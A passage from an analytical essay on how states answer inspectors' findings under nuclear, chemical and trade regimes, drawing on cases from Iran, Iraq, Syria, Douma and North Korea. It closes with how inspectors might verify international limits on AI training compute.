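More evidence had to come from outside Iran. The *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* credited the "active cooperation of Pakistan", from which Iran had obtained parts. In August 2005 a Western diplomat told AP that tests had traced the highly enriched particles to imported equipment. The agency also sampled a centrifuge that another country had bought from the same supply network. In February 2006 the IAEA still judged that the results supported a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched uranium. It had not yet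 explained the rest or the low enriched particles.

Iran's reply therefore undermined the most alarming inference, that the particles came from secret Iranian enrichment, even though many of Iran's other statements had been false. If the Board had dismissed the reply because of those false statements, it would probably have been wrong about the origin of most of the particles. It would still have been right that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, because Iran had failed to report many experiments and materials.

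A smaller question in the August 2003 report caused less difficulty. Inspectors had found depleted uranium particles at two Tehran facilities, and Iran suggested that shielded containers from other countries might have carried them in. The agency compared the particles with samples taken in those countries and concluded that the containers could have been the source.

### Particles near 84 per cent at Fordow, 2023

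Iran had declared that it was enriching uranium to at most 60 per cent at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant. On 21 January 2023 inspectors arrived unannounced and found that Iran had connected two cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, in a way it had not declared. The next day they took wipe samples where the plant samples its product. Some particles contained as much as 83.7 per cent U-235. Gulf News' *Uranium particles enriched to 83.7% found in Iran's underground Fordo nuclear site* reported that experts thought such a wide variation would look suspicious to inspectors.

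Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it started 60 per cent production in November, or when staff changed a feed cylinder. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), dated 28 February, reported both the finding and this explanation to the Board and noted that discussions were continuing. The Board thus learned of the problem while Iran was still answering, much as Goldschmidt would want.

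According to Arab News' *Uranium particles enriched to 83.7% found in Iran*, Iran's mission to the United Nations complained that the agency had prepared its report before a senior official's visit, which in Iran's view had resolved the matter. The complaint is hard to reconcile with the agency's report, which covers a meeting in Tehran on 23 February and a sample taken on 26 February.

Inspectors took that later sample from the cylinder that had collected the plant's highly enriched product since November, and it showed enrichment of up to 60 per cent. This was strong evidence against steady production at 84 per cent, at least for material that went into the cylinder, but it could not confirm a brief fluctuation. The plant had made 19.2 kilograms of the product by mid-February. If 100 grams of that had been enriched to 83.7 per cent and the rest to exactly 60, the average enrichment would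 have been only about 0.12 percentage points above 60.

To test the fluctuation itself, the agency needed the plant's operating data. Iran supplied the data in a series of meetings between 22 February and 19 March, and the agency compared them with its own measurements. According to the IAEA's next quarterly report, of 31 May (2023), the agency told Iran on 30 March that the information was "not inconsistent" with the explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. The agency also found no sign that anyone had accumulated uranium enriched above 60 per cent.

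The exchange took 67 days from the first sample, far less than the inquiry into Natanz. "Not inconsistent" is a cautious phrase that does not confirm that a fluctuation caused the particles. The agency also said that it could rule out diversion only after evaluating its annual stocktaking at the plant, which it was still doing at the end of May. Iran's explanation did not excuse the undeclared reconnection of the cascades. The agency had told Iran in January that this was inconsistent with its safeguards agreement, and Iran updated its declaration a month later.

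### Nerve agent on Iraqi warheads, 1998

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for finding and eliminating Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq had destroyed some of its special missile warheads on its own, so inspectors had to work out from buried fragments what the warheads had held. Iraq denied ever putting VX, a highly lethal nerve agent, into munitions.

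According to the Acronym Institute, a US Army laboratory in Maryland reported in 1998 that 11 of 46 samples contained traces of VX. UNSCOM passed the results to Iraq in June. Iraq rejected them, demanded further tests, and later accused the laboratory of fabrication. UNSCOM arranged new analyses in the United States, France and Switzerland (UNSCOM 1998).

The results differed from those of the first round. Neither the second American tests nor the Swiss tests found chemicals related to chemical weapons. The French laboratory found one breakdown product that could have come from a nerve agent, but Inter Press Service quoted the French experts' caveat that it could also have come from other compounds, "such as detergents". All three laboratories found traces of a decontamination compound, which might mean that somebody had cleaned the warheads.

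UNSCOM's *Letter dated 26 October 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) introduced the report of 17 experts from seven countries who had met in New York to consider the three sets of results. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Concludes Iraq Lied About Nerve Gas Arsenal*, two independent panels upheld the original American tests, which the experts took to show that Iraq had loaded VX into at least two warheads.

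The clean results contradict the first test less than Iraq suggested, because the laboratories tested different material. The Acronym Institute reports that inspectors retrieved the fragments for the new tests in July, after the first results. Still, if about a quarter of the 40 fragments sampled for the French and Swiss laboratories had carried VX traces, as in the first round, each laboratory should have found traces on nine or ten. The traces may have been confined to a few warheads, or the cleaning may have removed them unevenly. An error in the first round would also explain the difference, although the reviewers did not think there had been one.

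Iraq's demand for tests by other laboratories was much more useful than its charge of fabrication, because it produced evidence that Iraq could cite in its defence and that UNSCOM had to explain. But the new tests could not settle the dispute, partly because failing to find VX on one fragment is weak evidence about another. Duplicate portions of the original samples, like those the chemical convention lets an inspected state keep, would have allowed a closer comparison.

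UNSCOM's successor drew a similar lesson. UNMOVIC (2005) wrote that inspectors had first verified the warhead fragments in 1992 but did not have them thoroughly sampled and analysed until 1998. It introduced a rule that at least two approved outside laboratories should analyse samples independently. In a working document, UNMOVIC also sorted Iraq's unresolved issues into 29 groups. For each group it gave Iraq's statements, its own assessment and the steps Iraq could take to settle the matter. A government that receives such a list at least knows what evidence the inspectors would accept.

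### The Douma report

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed more than 40 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission reported on 1 March 2019 reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine gas. The mission had no mandate to name the attacker, but its account of two gas cylinders found in damaged buildings was consistent with a drop from the air. At the time, only the Syrian government and its allies had aircraft over the town.

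Syria and Russia argued that rebels had staged the scene in Douma. In April 2018, Russia had brought residents to The Hague to say that there had been no chemical attack. Both governments later objected to the final report's chemistry and its analysis of how the cylinders had landed, but by then the report had gone to every member of the convention.

Some of the OPCW's own inspectors also disagreed. In June 2018 one complained in an internal e-mail that a draft interim report misrepresented the evidence. The draft stated the team had enough evidence to conclude that chlorine, or a similar chemical, had probably come from the cylinders. The interim report published two weeks later omitted that conclusion. A second inspector, Ian Henderson, wrote an engineering assessment dated 27 February 2019, two days before the final report. He thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders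 by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. The public learned of both objections only when the documents leaked, in May and November 2019.

The dissenters and their supporters say that managers sidelined the dissenters and left out contrary evidence, including doubts about whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine exposure. José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, joined calls for the organisation to hear them. Fernando Arias, the Director-General at the time, replied that Henderson had not been a member of the mission and that the other inspector had left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis took place. He also said that three outside experts from different countries had studied the cylinders separately and reached the conclusions in the final report.

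In January 2023 a different OPCW team, which did have a mandate to identify attackers, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. The team had commissioned new expert work and considered the theory that the attack was staged. Syria had refused to deal with the team, and so missed its best opportunity to submit evidence for its own version of events.

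On balance, the evidence favours the OPCW's conclusion, since a second team with new specialists reached a compatible result and went further. But that team belonged to the same organisation, so its result is less reassuring to people who distrust the first team. A joint examination of the cylinders by experts acceptable to both sides might have helped, but Syria told the OPCW in July 2021 that an air strike had destroyed them the month before.

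The June 2018 e-mail is the strongest argument in this case for showing drafts to critics. It arrived while the authors could still change the text, and the published version did not include the disputed conclusion. Henderson's assessment and the two governments' objections came when the report was finished or nearly finished, and by then the OPCW was defending a published position.

### What made a reply useful

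Iran's two successful replies described physical events that should have left traces. Contaminated imported parts would have spread one pattern of particles, and secret enrichment would probably have spread another. A fluctuation at start-up should have shown up in the plant's operating data. The agency knew what to look for, and what it found could have contradicted Iran.

The claim about imported parts also went against Iran's interests. Iran had been describing its centrifuge programme as home-grown, and to blame foreign parts it had to admit buying them through intermediaries. An admission like this deserves more weight than a convenient story about a hot storeroom, although a government might still confess to smuggling to hide something worse.

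The best evidence came from sources the accused state did not control. At Natanz, these were Pakistan and the country that supplied the extra centrifuge. But a supplier might want to say that the particles came from somewhere else, so the IAEA asked to take its own samples at the source instead of relying on the supplier's figures. At Fordow, no other government was involved, and the agency checked Iran's data against its own records. This was quicker, but it gave outsiders less evidence to assess.

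Replies that attacked the inspectors' honesty corrected very little. The charge that an American laboratory had invented its results gave nobody anything to measure, whereas the request for a second laboratory did. Iran's successes in these two cases do not show that its replies were reliable in general, since the IAEA was far less satisfied with its later answers about several undeclared sites.

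### How much replies could improve accuracy

Even good inspectors can raise more false alarms than true ones if breaches are rare. Suppose they inspect 1,000 sites, five of which have a hidden breach. They detect 90 per cent of the breaches and raise a false alarm at 2 per cent of the innocent sites. Replies then lead them to withdraw 80 per cent of the false alarms, but also 10 per cent of the true ones. These figures are all assumed for illustration.

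| | Real breaches flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before replies | 4.5 | 19.9 | 18% |
| After replies | 4.05 | 3.98 | 50% |

Before states reply, more than four in five alerts are wrong, which fits the view in *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution* that such problems normally have innocent causes. After the replies, the remaining alerts are about as likely to be right as wrong. A governing body could take these much more seriously, and about 16 innocent states would have avoided an accusation.

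Replies also lead the inspectors to dismiss one in ten of the real breaches they had detected, or 0.45 per 1,000 inspections. They had already missed 0.5 per 1,000, so the total missed nearly doubles, to 0.95. Replies therefore clear about 35 innocent states for every guilty one. Whether this is acceptable depends on the treaty. Few governments would accept it if the breach were a nearly finished nuclear weapon, but many would if it were a mislabelled drum of solvent.

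The improvement comes entirely from the gap between the two clearance rates. If guilty states could explain away 80 per cent of the true alerts, as innocent states do with the false ones, the inspectors would lose most of their detections, and still only 18 per cent of the remaining alerts would be real.

The share of remaining alerts that are true can also make a lax system look better than it is. If guilty states persuaded the inspectors to drop 30 per cent of true alerts instead of 10, that share would fall only from 50 to 44 per cent, but the inspectors would lose three times as many real breaches. A secretariat that judged its procedures by how often its final reports proved correct might hardly notice these extra losses.

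This is why it matters so much whether a third party can check a reply. Inspectors could have wrongly cleared Iran if they had accepted its explanation for the missing gas on trust. Instead, they took samples where Iran said the leaking cylinders had stood. Requiring some outside evidence before an explanation can close a serious case would slow down honest states too, but it should widen the gap between the two rates.

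### Draft reports at the World Trade Organization

It would be better to count how often inspectors change their findings after a reply than to assume figures. World Trade Organization panels, which rule on trade disputes between governments, come closer to allowing such a count. A panel sends the parties an interim report, and they can comment on it before the panel issues the final version (Cato Institute, 2019).

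The exchange can be fairly quick. In one set of proceedings in 2011, according to the WTO, the panel issued its interim reports on 18 February. The United States, the European Union, Mexico and China asked for changes on 4 March and commented on each other's requests on 18 March, so each could object if another tried to reopen a lost argument through a drafting point. The chemical weapons and test-ban rules give the requesting state no equivalent right to answer an inspected state's proposed changes to a draft.

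Panels also explain what they did with the comments. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Evolving Role of Precedent in WTO Dispute Settlement* (2019) quotes a panel in a dispute between Canada and the United States. The panel accepted some American edits because they didn't affect its analysis or findings. It refused to remove a reference to "cogent reasons", after Canada argued that the United States was trying to reopen the issue too late. None of the three arms control rules on reports requires an explanation of which requests succeeded and why.

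These two examples do not show how often interim review corrects a real mistake. Someone could find out by sorting the requests in the published reports into factual corrections, changes of wording and attempts to reargue the case. The result might not hold for inspections, because a trade panel hears both sides at length before it writes its draft. Inspectors may have heard only a plant manager and an escort, so their drafts could well contain more errors that a state can correct.

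### Errors that leave no record

All four disputes became public because they were serious, contested or both. Most problems are resolved much earlier and confidentially, so outsiders cannot see how many began with an inspector's mistake. If states' replies had quietly corrected thousands of such mistakes, that would be good evidence for hearing the state first.

The public record also misses the opposite failure, in which a government deceives inspectors, they close the file, and nobody learns that there was an error to count. Famous cases therefore leave out both the easiest corrections and the most successful lies, and we can't tell from them which omission is larger.

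The OPCW's published counts of issues requiring further attention help only a little, since they do not show how many of those issues ended because the inspectors had made a mistake, because the state had made one, or because both sides accepted an explanation that nobody could check. The OPCW and the IAEA could publish that breakdown without naming any country.

Such figures could replace the assumed 80 per cent in the example, but not the 10 per cent, because a false clearance looks like any other closed case. Mock inspections might supply a rough estimate of the latter. The organisers could hide a breach at some sites and an innocent oddity at others, give the hosts time to prepare their explanations, and count how often the inspectors believed false ones.

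## When a reply only buys time

Iran's explanation for the particles at Natanz was largely right, but the inquiry took more than two years to show this. A government with something to hide can also ask for more time. Goldschmidt and others who want inspectors to report at once believe that such governments use the time to clean up sites and delay a decision. This claim can be checked against the long disputes with North Korea, Iran and Syria, because the IAEA and the OPCW have published dates for many of the events.

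### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and inspections began the next month. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies began to appear in July. North Korea had declared a small amount of plutonium and said it came from a single operation in 1990 to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. If so, the plutonium should have matched the waste from that operation, but it did not. In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then the Director General, compared the plutonium and the waste to gloves from different pairs. He thought there must be undeclared plutonium to match the waste and undeclared waste to match the plutonium.

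In September North Korea let IAEA officials make brief visits to two places. One was unrelated to nuclear work. At the other, the officials saw what looked like a one-storey building with military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later revealed a lower storey, hidden by landscaping, that looked like a waste store. Other pictures from that autumn showed a second probable waste site being buried under earth, with trees and shrubs planted on top and the road to it removed.

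Between 30 November and 21 February, the two sides exchanged cables and held four rounds of talks about the inconsistencies. Blix first asked for an informal visit to the two suspected waste sites, then formally requested a special inspection on 9 February. Six days later North Korea offered more talks and repeated that the sites were military.

Blix sent his written report to the Board on 22 February. Three days later the Board called for access and told him to report back within a month. On 10 March North Korea declined to receive inspectors, citing an American and South Korean military exercise, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Blix then warned that he would report non-compliance if inspectors still had no access when the Board met on 31 March. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April.

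This case supports Goldschmidt. About seven months passed between the first inconsistencies and Blix's report to the Board, and North Korea altered a site in that time. The Board then needed only 38 days. The early part of the wait was reasonable. Blix told the Security Council that closer investigation normally clears up such inconsistencies, and it did clear up some of North Korea's smaller ones. By October, however, the agency had seen enough to ask the Board for help.

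An earlier deadline would have brought an earlier finding, but probably no better access. When the Board set a deadline, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. The earth and trees also hid the evidence but didn't destroy it. By Blix's figures, each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so inspectors could probably still have taken useful samples in 1993 if North Korea had let them in.

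### Iran's undeclared locations, 2019 to 2026

The Iranian dispute lasted much longer. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 26 February, traces it to 2019, when the agency asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities. The questions eventually covered four places. The agency gave Iran the detailed information behind its questions, so Iran knew more about what it had to answer than a state that receives only a vague query.

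Inspectors found particles of processed uranium in samples they took at Turquzabad in February 2019 and, in 2020, at Varamin and a place the agency calls "Marivan". The agency believes that Varamin was a pilot plant for processing uranium ore until 2003, and that containers from there ended up at Turquzabad.

Iran's answers on these two sites gave the inspectors very little to test. In June 2023 it said that it had "exhausted all its efforts" to find the source of the particles, and that neither place had ever held nuclear activity or storage. In August it told the agency that workers had dismantled all the containers at Turquzabad, and promised information about where the pieces had gone. It had not supplied that information by February 2025. In June 2025 Iran wrote that its security authorities had found further clues pointing to sabotage as the cause of the contamination.

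Iran had more success with Marivan, where in 2023 it offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium and the agency stopped treating the matter as outstanding. However, the agency did not change its assessment that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear-related work at the site.

The head of the safeguards department told the Board about Turquzabad on 7 November 2019, but the Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until 12 June 2025, when it voted 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions. In between, it adopted resolutions asking Iran to cooperate, including two in 2022 and two in 2024.

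Negotiation may have contributed to the gap between those pairs of resolutions. In March 2023 Iran said in a joint statement with the IAEA that it was ready to provide more information and access. The IAEA recorded limited progress until June and very little after that. In September Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors. Its safeguards agreement formally allowed this, but the agency complained that it seriously affected inspections. The joint statement gave governors who disliked confrontation a reason to wait, even after progress had largely stopped.

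A deadline in 2019 would have come too late to save most of the physical evidence. Iran had demolished most of the buildings at Varamin in 2004. Satellite images show scraping at Turquzabad from early November 2018, three months before inspectors took samples. The agency believes some containers were moved intact from the site in 2018 to an unknown destination.

It could have brought a Board decision years earlier, before the Fordow plant started producing uranium enriched to 60 per cent in November 2022. It is doubtful that an earlier decision would have restrained Iran. Fordow started that production in the same month as the Board's second resolution of 2022, which suggests censure can also harden a government's position.

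The finding of non-compliance did not improve access either. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed nuclear sites there. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, cites reports that Israel timed its strikes to the resolution and used it to justify war. She objects that such a finding does not prove that a state has a secret weapons programme.

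By February 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan*, Iran was refusing to let inspectors into its enrichment sites or to say what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent before the attacks. At the Board's request, the Director General now reports to the Security Council in parallel, including in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), issued on 4 June. Governors who feared losing access therefore had a serious reason to hesitate, although six years of hesitation had produced few answers.

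### Lavisan-Shian: closing a question without an answer

Iran levelled the fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, in 2003 and 2004. Inspectors visited in 2004, and by 2021 the agency saw no point in going back. It believes people there drilled a disc of uranium metal into flakes and treated the flakes chemically on at least two occasions.

In January 2022 the IAEA told Iran that the matter was "no longer outstanding at that stage". The agency gave three reasons, all at least partly Iran's doing: Iran was providing too little information, it had levelled the site, and too much time had passed.

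The agency uses the same label for Marivan, where Iran had offered an explanation. The label did not clear Iran, since the agency kept its assessment and returned to the site in its comprehensive report of May 2025. That report directly linked all four locations to some missing nuclear material for the first time, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). But a government could still conclude from the label that it can get a question off the list by demolishing a building and waiting. A separate category for matters "closed without an explanation" would let governors see at a glance which questions a state had not explained.

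No deadline set in 2019 could have helped here. Inspectors needed to reach the site before the bulldozers did, sixteen years earlier.

### Syria's chemical declaration, 2014 to 2026

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. In April 2014 an OPCW team began asking about gaps in the declaration. By February 2021 the two sides had held 24 rounds of consultations, according to the OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023).

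Syria had an unusually full right to see the inspectors' evidence. Its officials watched every interview and the collection of every sample, and the inspectors gave them copies of recordings, photographs and laboratory results. This was fair to an innocent government, but it also let a guilty one hear exactly what each witness said.

The talks did get Syria to disclose more. By September 2023 it had amended its declaration 17 times, adding a production facility, research on five more chemical warfare agents and several thousand munitions. But it had resolved only four of the 24 issues the team had raised. In many cases it told the team that the original documents did not exist or that it could not obtain them.

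Meanwhile, Syria's forces kept using chemical weapons. Investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations attributed nine attacks between 2014 and 2018 to the Syrian government or its forces.

The consultations then stopped for more than two and a half years. Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, whom the OPCW had sent there many times before, as Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) pointed out. The United Nations reported that Syria would hold the 25th round only if the expert was excluded. With Syria's agreement, the OPCW tried to continue by letter and sent a list of missing documents in September 2022. A year later, Syria had sent nothing that could help close any issue.

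In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and related facilities and resolve all the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this. More than six months after the deadline passed, the member states suspended its voting rights, but Syria still met none of the demands.

Syria's government changed in December 2024, when Bashar al-Assad fell, and the new authorities let the OPCW's teams in. In April 2025 two Syrian experts gave the teams information that the former authorities had never revealed, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025). The OPCW's May 2026 report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), indicates what the old declaration may have left out. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW had information about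 more than 100 others. At several of these, inspectors had recently found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

Some of the rockets were of the type used in the Ghouta attack of August 2013, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria's representative told the Security Council that his government had handed over more than 60,000 pages. If those pages include the papers the old government called unobtainable, its excuse was false, but the OPCW was still analysing the boxes it had received.

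Abdulghany (2026), in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. The OPCW's May report makes no finding on intent, and Russia's delegate complained that the organisation was assigning blame too quickly. Still, innocent mistakes could hardly explain hidden munitions at several sites after ten years of questions.

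The OPCW could not make Assad's government tell the truth, but it never accepted the declaration as complete. When new officials replaced that government, 19 of the then 26 issues were still open, and the OPCW had samples and interview records to compare with the new evidence. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

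Syria had recovered its vote by then, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported in July. In late May it had not completed any of the measures demanded in 2020, but the member states had changed the rule the previous November so that the Council could take account of "any progress made".

### Who caused the delay?

| Case | First question | Exchanges | What the state did meanwhile | Decision |
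|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | July 1992 | Four rounds of talks from November, plus inspections and cables | Covered a probable waste site | Non-compliance, April 1993 |
| Iran, three locations | 2019 | "Numerous interactions", in the Board's words | Withdrew approval of inspectors and produced 60 per cent uranium | Non-compliance, June 2025 |
| Iran, Lavisan-Shian | 2019, after a visit in 2004 | Part of the same exchange | Had already levelled the site | IAEA stopped pursuing it, January 2022 |
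| Syria | April 2014 | 24 rounds by February 2021 | Used chemical weapons and refused a visa | 90-day demand, July 2020; vote suspended, April 2021 |

Supporters of a prior hearing can reply that these delays had other causes. A right to answer does not include a right to keep inspectors out, and it does not oblige a committee of governments to go on waiting after hearing the answer.

Decisions on Iran and Syria each took more than five years, even though the secretariats reported while the states were still replying. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance five years and seven months after the statement of November 2019. The OPCW's Executive Council received its team's first report on Syria in October 2014 and issued its 90-day demand five years and nine months later. The procedure in both cases was close to the parallel hearing that Goldschmidt's supporters want.

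Politics accounts for much of this. Neither the IAEA's Board nor its General Conference has tried to define non-compliance, as Alvira notes, so governors can always argue that a case is not yet serious enough. In November 2017, the Security Council failed to agree on renewing the joint investigation that had blamed Syria's government for several attacks. The OPCW's member states had to set up a new team, which began work in June 2019.

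That argument is less convincing for North Korea, where most of the delay came before the Board had a written report. It also leaves out how an exchange can affect politics. As long as another meeting is scheduled, a government that wants to avoid a vote can say that the process is working. Iran's joint statement of 2023 gave governors that option without committing Iran to any deadline.

These cases do not test Goldschmidt's wider proposal. If reports counted as reports of non-compliance by default, and a missed deadline automatically led to a special inspection, governments opposed to action would have to stop it rather than postpone it. In North Korea, though, even a formal demand backed by the Board did not get inspectors the access they sought.

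Deadlines are therefore better at forcing a decision than at obtaining evidence. They would probably have affected the date of the Iranian finding more than what inspectors could see at Lavisan-Shian. When evidence can disappear, inspectors need early access, and the nuclear protocol allows them to seek it before they hear the state's explanation.

### Clarification between governments

The exchanges described so far were between a state and a secretariat. Governments can also question each other formally, and these procedures do have deadlines. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government can question another directly or through the Executive Council.

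When a government asks a question through the Council, the Director-General has 24 hours to forward it, the suspected state has 10 days to reply, and the Council has another 24 hours to pass the reply on. The government should therefore have an answer within 12 days. If it considers the answer inadequate, it can have the Council ask again. The Council may also call for a group of experts, normally from the secretariat's staff, to examine the available information. If the government is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the Council, in which the suspected state may take part.

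The article sets no deadline for the second reply or for the experts. If the second round also took 12 days, 36 days would remain before the 60th day after the original request. From that day, or earlier if it believes the matter is urgent, a government with unresolved doubts may request a special session of all the member states. It may also request a challenge inspection at any time. A suspected state can therefore prolong the correspondence without preventing the other government from taking either step.

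The rules on the quality of a reply are much weaker. The suspected state must explain how its answer resolves the concern, but in a direct exchange no third party judges whether it does. Russia answered questions about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny partly with questions of its own. Under Article IX, counter-questions can put the accusers under the same deadline as the accused. The public then sees two sets of unanswered questions, and the original set becomes easier to ignore.

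Some counter-questions are fair. A government accused because of a laboratory result may need to know how the laboratory handled the sample before responding. It would help if the secretariat recorded the government's questions separately from the original ones, and listed which of the original ones the government had answered. The government could then ask about the laboratory's method without that request replacing a reply about the poison.

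Cuba's 1997 complaint about crop-eating insects shows that the accuser can misuse a public exchange too. The United States answered with flight records, the sort of evidence inspectors want, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to check such records and report the result. A deadline would have produced the records sooner without resolving the uncertainty.

The test-ban treaty allows 48 hours for a direct reply, which favors states that already have evidence. If a mine collapse caused a tremor, the government should be able to name the mine and send readings from its nearest seismic station in that time, but it could not complete an accident investigation. A sensible reply would give the facts available on the second day and a date for the rest. A government that then missed its own date would have less excuse for the delay.

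### Signs of stalling

Inspectors have to judge from a state's behaviour whether it is stalling, because they cannot wait for a change of government to find out. The same few kinds of behaviour recur in these disputes, but none of them is proof of stalling.

A changing story is the easiest sign of stalling to notice, but also the easiest to misread. Iran said for years that no nuclear activity had taken place at the contaminated sites, and then cited sabotage. But it had also changed its story repeatedly before giving a largely correct account of the Natanz particles, and Syria's 17 amendments made its declaration more accurate. The timing of a change is more informative than the change itself. A government that corrects its account before inspectors find the error deserves more credit than one that does so only after a laboratory result.

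A related tactic is to reopen points already settled. In February 2024 Iran corrected its accounts for a uranium conversion plant, and the IAEA considered a discrepancy there resolved. The agency then told Iran that uranium was missing from old experiments at a laboratory that had sent material to the plant. Iran replied that the agency was wrong and that the plant's accounts would have to change again. Iran may have had a point, since the two sets of figures were connected, but it needed to show its calculations.

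An answer without checkable evidence is a stronger sign of stalling, especially when it follows a precise request. In 2024 the OPCW was still asking Syria for verifiable and scientifically plausible explanations of unexpected chemicals at two declared sites (OPCW, 2024). It had shared the first results in February 2021, and three rounds of consultations and several diplomatic notes had not settled the matter. Iran's claim that it had dismantled the containers at Turquzabad could in principle be checked, but only if Iran said where the pieces were. Inspectors can make stalling easier to recognise by asking for a particular object, document or person, because the state then has to produce it or explain why it cannot.

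Conditions on access require more care, because states have real secrets and treaties allow them to protect these. One useful test is whether the state accepts an alternative that meets its stated concern. When North Korea objected that the suspected waste sites were military, Blix offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, provided inspectors could still take samples. North Korea still refused to discuss special inspections at all, which made its security argument much less believable. Syria's objection to one expert fails a similar test, because Syria had received the same person for years. By September 1993 North Korea's atomic energy minister was calling the whole dispute a political issue, in a letter circulated by the IAEA (1993), so by then no arrangement for protecting a building would have satisfied him.

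Altering a site is the most serious of these signs, because an apology or a later document cannot restore the soil. Satellite images can also show when the change was made. Governments demolish buildings for ordinary reasons too, so inspectors should ask for the contract and the work order, and ask where the rubble went. Moving evidence raises the same concern. Syria reported that an air strike had destroyed the two gas cylinders from Douma, but they were supposed to be 60 kilometres away. According to Al-Bab, Syria had moved them without authorisation and ignored the OPCW's request for information about what remained.

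A simple checklist could make the new Syrian government's behaviour look like the old government's. In January 2026, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo, and in May the OPCW was still waiting for Syria's written comments on an assessment of the help the country needed. But the new authorities opened an investigation into the cylinders and reported its preliminary findings, and meanwhile they were handing over documents and helping inspectors reach undeclared sites.

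Some of the delay also occurred without anyone stalling. The OPCW withdrew its staff from Syria in March 2026 because of threats in the region and sent a team back at the beginning of May. It had collected samples from buried barrels on 11 January, and it shared a summary of the results with Syria on 11 May. If the Council ever counts how long Syria took to explain what was in the barrels, it should count from 11 May.

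## What a state could correct in a finding about AI training

States could also stall an AI inspectorate, but they would have to explain a different kind of evidence. Developers train an AI model by running a huge computation, often on thousands of specialised chips, that gradually adjusts the numbers, or weights, on which the model's answers depend. The same chips can later serve the model, or run it to answer users' requests. Some treaty proposals would limit the size of a training run, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Inspectors would then have to work out how many operations a building full of chips had performed, and for what purpose. They could not measure a finished computation again, as they can reweigh a can of plutonium, so a dispute would mostly concern records and instrument readings.

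### What inspectors would measure

The simplest measurement is a count of the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compares this to the itemised list of material that a nuclear plant gives the IAEA. An AI data centre could submit a similar list of its hardware in confidence, though Krawec rates the idea as hard to achieve while no organisation has the power to demand it.

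A chip count gives an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done, and power readings help to show how much it did. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think inspectors could convert a site's energy use into a rough number of operations, but warn that such estimates may reveal only large violations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given power record allows. Their method does not show what the computation was for.

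Network traffic gives a better idea of what chips are being used for, because chips that train a model together have to exchange a great deal of data. Scher and Thiergart would use this to prevent violations as well as detect them. They describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to users but not the data needed for a large training run across groups.

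Inspectors could also ask the operator for a log of every job. They would re-run a sample of the logged work in a data centre both sides trust, then check whether enough unexplained chip time remained for a violation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine these technical checks with whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They caution that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible.

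### Plans with little room for a reply

These proposals go into far more detail about sensors than about what a state may say when a sensor raises an alarm. Baker and colleagues come closest to addressing this, in an appendix on ambiguous findings. They would begin with a request for clarification, and they cite arms control experience to support a permanent commission where the parties can resolve misunderstandings. If that failed, inspectors could investigate the suspicious site more intensively, ask for more intrusive access or, in extreme cases, demand a pause. The appendix does not propose giving the state a comment period, a copy of the evidence or the right to attach its reply to a report.

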